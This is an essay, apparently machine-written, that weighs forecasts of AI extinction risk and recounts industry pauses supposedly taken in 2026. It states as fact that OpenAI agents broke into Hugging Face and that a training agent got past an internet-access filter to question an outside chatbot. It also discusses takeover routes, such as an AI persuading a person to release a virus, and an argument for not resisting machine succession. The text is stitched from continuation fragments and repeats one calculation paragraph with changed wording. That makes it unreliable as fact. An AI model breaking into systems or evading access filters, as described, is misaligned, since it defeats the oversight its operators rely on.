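The investor Marc Andreessen argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI will improve almost everything people do. He dismisses the risk of extinction as a category error because, he says, AI is code that people own and control, and it isn't alive and doesn't want anything. But AI systems can take harmful actions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, and forecasting such actions doesn't depend on whether the systems have desires in the human sense.

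Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes a much more precise prediction. He wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and that it could then fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Ten years of powerful AI with little medical progress would refute this. He acknowledged that clinical trials cause delays but argued that the delays would shrink if new drugs worked much better. The essay forecasts the benefits if everything goes right, so it isn't evidence that things are unlikely to go wrong.

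Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) tries to connect the benefits of AI to survival. It suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the usual argument, and says the result sounds much more plausible. AI might help people deflect an asteroid or design a vaccine against any virus, including one made with AI.

Comparing the sizes of the risks is a better guide than how plausible each version sounds. If all other dangers gave humanity a 1% chance of extinction this century and AI halved it, AI would improve the chance of survival only if its own extinction risk were below about half a percentage point. Even Belrose and Pope's estimate of a 1% chance of AI takeover would be too high if takeovers usually ended in extinction.

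Andreessen argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and in a later manifesto he calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder". About 62 million people die each year. Even if AI would have saved every one of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of AI killing all 8.3 billion people by more than 0.75 percentage points. This calculation counts only people alive now and treats every death as equally bad. It also assumes that a delay would make people safer, which Andreessen denies. Still, anyone who opposes a pause because it would cause deaths needs an estimate of the risk as much as anyone who supports a pause.

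### Everyone dies, if anyone builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies grow an AI model's goals through training instead of designing them, so nobody can choose those goals precisely. They compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They expect a superintelligence to likewise pursue strange goals, few of which would be best served by keeping humans alive. They also argue that it would win any conflict with people, and that nobody could learn from the mistake because the first failure would kill everyone.

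To be 95% sure of this conclusion, a reader would have to be almost 99% sure, on average, of each of those four steps, given the ones before it. Reviewers doubted several of them. The philosopher William MacAskill found the comparison with evolution weak, since developers can test and adjust a model in ways that evolution never could. He also objected that an AI with slightly wrong goals wouldn't necessarily want to kill everybody. Clara Collier complained in the magazine Asterisk that the claim about having only one chance depends on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, for which the book gives little argument. If abilities grow gradually, people will see many smaller failures first. The blogger Scott Alexander thought the central argument was good, but he was less convinced by the book's story of how a particular AI might take over.

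Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is precise about the outcome and the condition but gives no date. Its main weakness is that people can check little of it beforehand. Good behaviour by weaker systems wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares much, since they expect the fatal change in behaviour to appear only once a system could defeat humanity.

Heidy Khlaaf wants such claims to be falsifiable and is troubled by the steps they leave out. In the CNN article, she gave the example of nuclear weapons, whose control systems aren't connected to the internet. Even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. Eric Xing added that plans for chemical weapons are already online, but laws and controls on materials mostly stop people from using them. Soares answered that he isn't worried about an AI stealing nuclear weapons but about one that "can start from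 almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes".

Soares could be right, since a weaker player can't list all of a stronger player's winning moves. But his answer also protects the prediction from any particular objection, because if someone shows that one route is closed, he can say that a superintelligence would find another. Thomas Larsen suggested that an AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, which is a more useful answer because people can investigate it. Stuxnet did reach its target with human help, and the experiments on persuasion suggest that an AI might be good at recruiting helpers. But persuading someone to carry a weapon into a guarded building is far harder than persuading them to give to charity, and nobody has shown that an AI could do it reliably.

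Khlaaf's demand applies just as well to the optimists. "Zero concerns" is no easier to test than near-certain doom.

The book is confident but not fatalistic, since it ends by asking governments to agree on a worldwide halt. If such an agreement cut the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence this century to 5%, even someone certain that a superintelligence would kill everybody could put the chance of extinction from one this century at only 5%. Soares also told CNN that robots able to build more robots would take humans silently past a point of no return, and added, "You have to stop before then."

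### Replacement as destiny

Some people believe that machines will replace humans whatever anyone does, and a few of them look forward to it. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would displace us, and he saw them as humanity's descendants. Lovelock felt much the same about his cyborgs. Like other futurists, Moravec predicted the technology better than its consequences. He expected a supercomputer costing about $10 million to have the computing power of a human brain by 2010. Computers reached the speed he specified roughly on time, but none of them had human abilities in 2010.

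Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession". In an interview two years later, he argued that humanity has no single authority that could decide to stop. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He concluded that machines, or people enhanced by machines, will inevitably take over.

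Each step is plausible, but "inevitable" is too strong. Countries have no common government, yet they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton's conclusion also has no date, so it could be right even if machines take thousands of years to replace us. And since he includes enhanced people among the possible successors, his prediction could come true without anyone dying.

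Whether replacement will happen is a different question from whether it ought to, so people can combine their answers in four ways:

| | Replacement would be good | Replacement would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| People can't prevent it | Moravec and Sutton | Those who have given up hope |
| People can prevent it | Those who would work to bring it about | Yudkowsky and Soares |

Evidence about technology bears on the rows of this table but can't settle the columns, which depend on what people value. Even a proof that machines will replace us wouldn't show that we should help them, just as the fact that everyone dies eventually doesn't justify murder. Sutton's advice not to resist also fits badly with his prediction, because if nothing could stop the succession, there would be little reason to advise against resisting it.

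People who consider disaster unavoidable are harder to find in print, perhaps because they see no reason to argue. Yudkowsky came close to this view in April 2022, when he announced that his institute would aim for "death with dignity" because survival had become so unlikely. But he still thought people could improve the odds. He measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so doubling them from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as doubling them from 1:1 to 2:1.

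The belief that nobody can stop AI is also convenient for those who build it. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a technology determines its own future. On this point they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares and disagree with Sutton.

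### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Predicting an eclipse has no effect on the Moon, but predicting a disaster may prompt people to prevent it, and predicting safety may lead them to drop their guard. In 2009, when small tremors were frightening residents of L'Aquila, Italy, an official told them there was no danger. About a week later, an earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives of some victims said the victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

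A warning can also speed up the development it warns about, because someone who hears that superintelligence will be all-powerful may decide to build it first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate general AI development, partly by getting people interested in it.

A small calculation shows what this does to a public forecast. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% if nobody takes precautions, and each percentage point in the forecast prompts enough caution to lower the risk by 0.6 points. If a forecaster announces a risk of *a* per cent, the real risk becomes:

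20 − 0.6*a*

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20% if nobody reacts, and each percentage point in a public forecast leads people to cut that risk by 0.6 points. A forecast of 20% then leaves a real risk of 8%, while a forecast of 2% leaves one of 18.8%. Only a forecast of 12.5% matches the risk that remains after people hear it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast always exists if people's reactions contain no sudden jumps. But governments may well react in jumps. Suppose they ban a technology once the forecast reaches 10%, which cuts the risk to 1%, and do nothing at lower forecasts, which leaves it at 20%. Then no public forecast can be right, because every number below 10% is too low and every number from 10% up is too high.

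### The pauses of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work in the months after the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. The companies were reacting to things their systems had already done. Jacob Coxon's warning can't have caused these pauses, because he didn't resign until 8 September.

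His warning did change the debate. A day later, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) counted more than 110 million views of his post. Fortune (2026) suggests the warning spread further than earlier ones partly because the Hugging Face attack had given people a tangible example. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

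OpenAI stopped much more of its work after 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

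Not everyone slowed down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI kept publishing, and on 6 October it released the mathematical manuscripts that Klainerman discusses, which were produced by an unreleased model.

The pauses count against the idea that nothing can change how companies build AI, since a few incidents changed it within weeks, but they don't prove that people can prevent a catastrophe. A fatalist can reply that a two-week pause is about 0.4% of a decade and only delays the outcome. That would be a good reply if the companies had merely waited, but OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. If those work, later systems will be safer than they would have been.

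Fatalism can still seem true to each company separately. Suppose three companies could each build a system dangerous enough to cause a disaster. If only one stops, it achieves little, so each can honestly say that development will continue anyway. But if all three stop, there is no disaster. This is why Amodei wants coordination as well as voluntary restraint, and why the fatalism Coxon heard among his colleagues can help bring about the predicted outcome.

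This makes it hard to give credit for a forecast. If no catastrophe happens, the two forecasters who announced 20% and 2% in the calculation above get Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.0004. The one who gave the warning scores a hundred times worse, although the warning cut the real risk by more than half. If people take precautions and survive, sceptics can call the warning a false alarm and its author can call it a success, and survival alone can't show which of them is right.

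Conditional forecasts avoid part of this problem. A forecaster can say that the risk is 20% without a ban and 1% with one, and both numbers can be right whatever the government decides. But only one of the conditions will come about, so nobody can check the other number directly. Klainerman cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If companies and governments do slow AI down together, humanity's survival to 2029 won't count against his forecast. To score it, people would first have to agree on whether the pauses of 2026 were a coordinated slowdown or several companies stopping for their own reasons.
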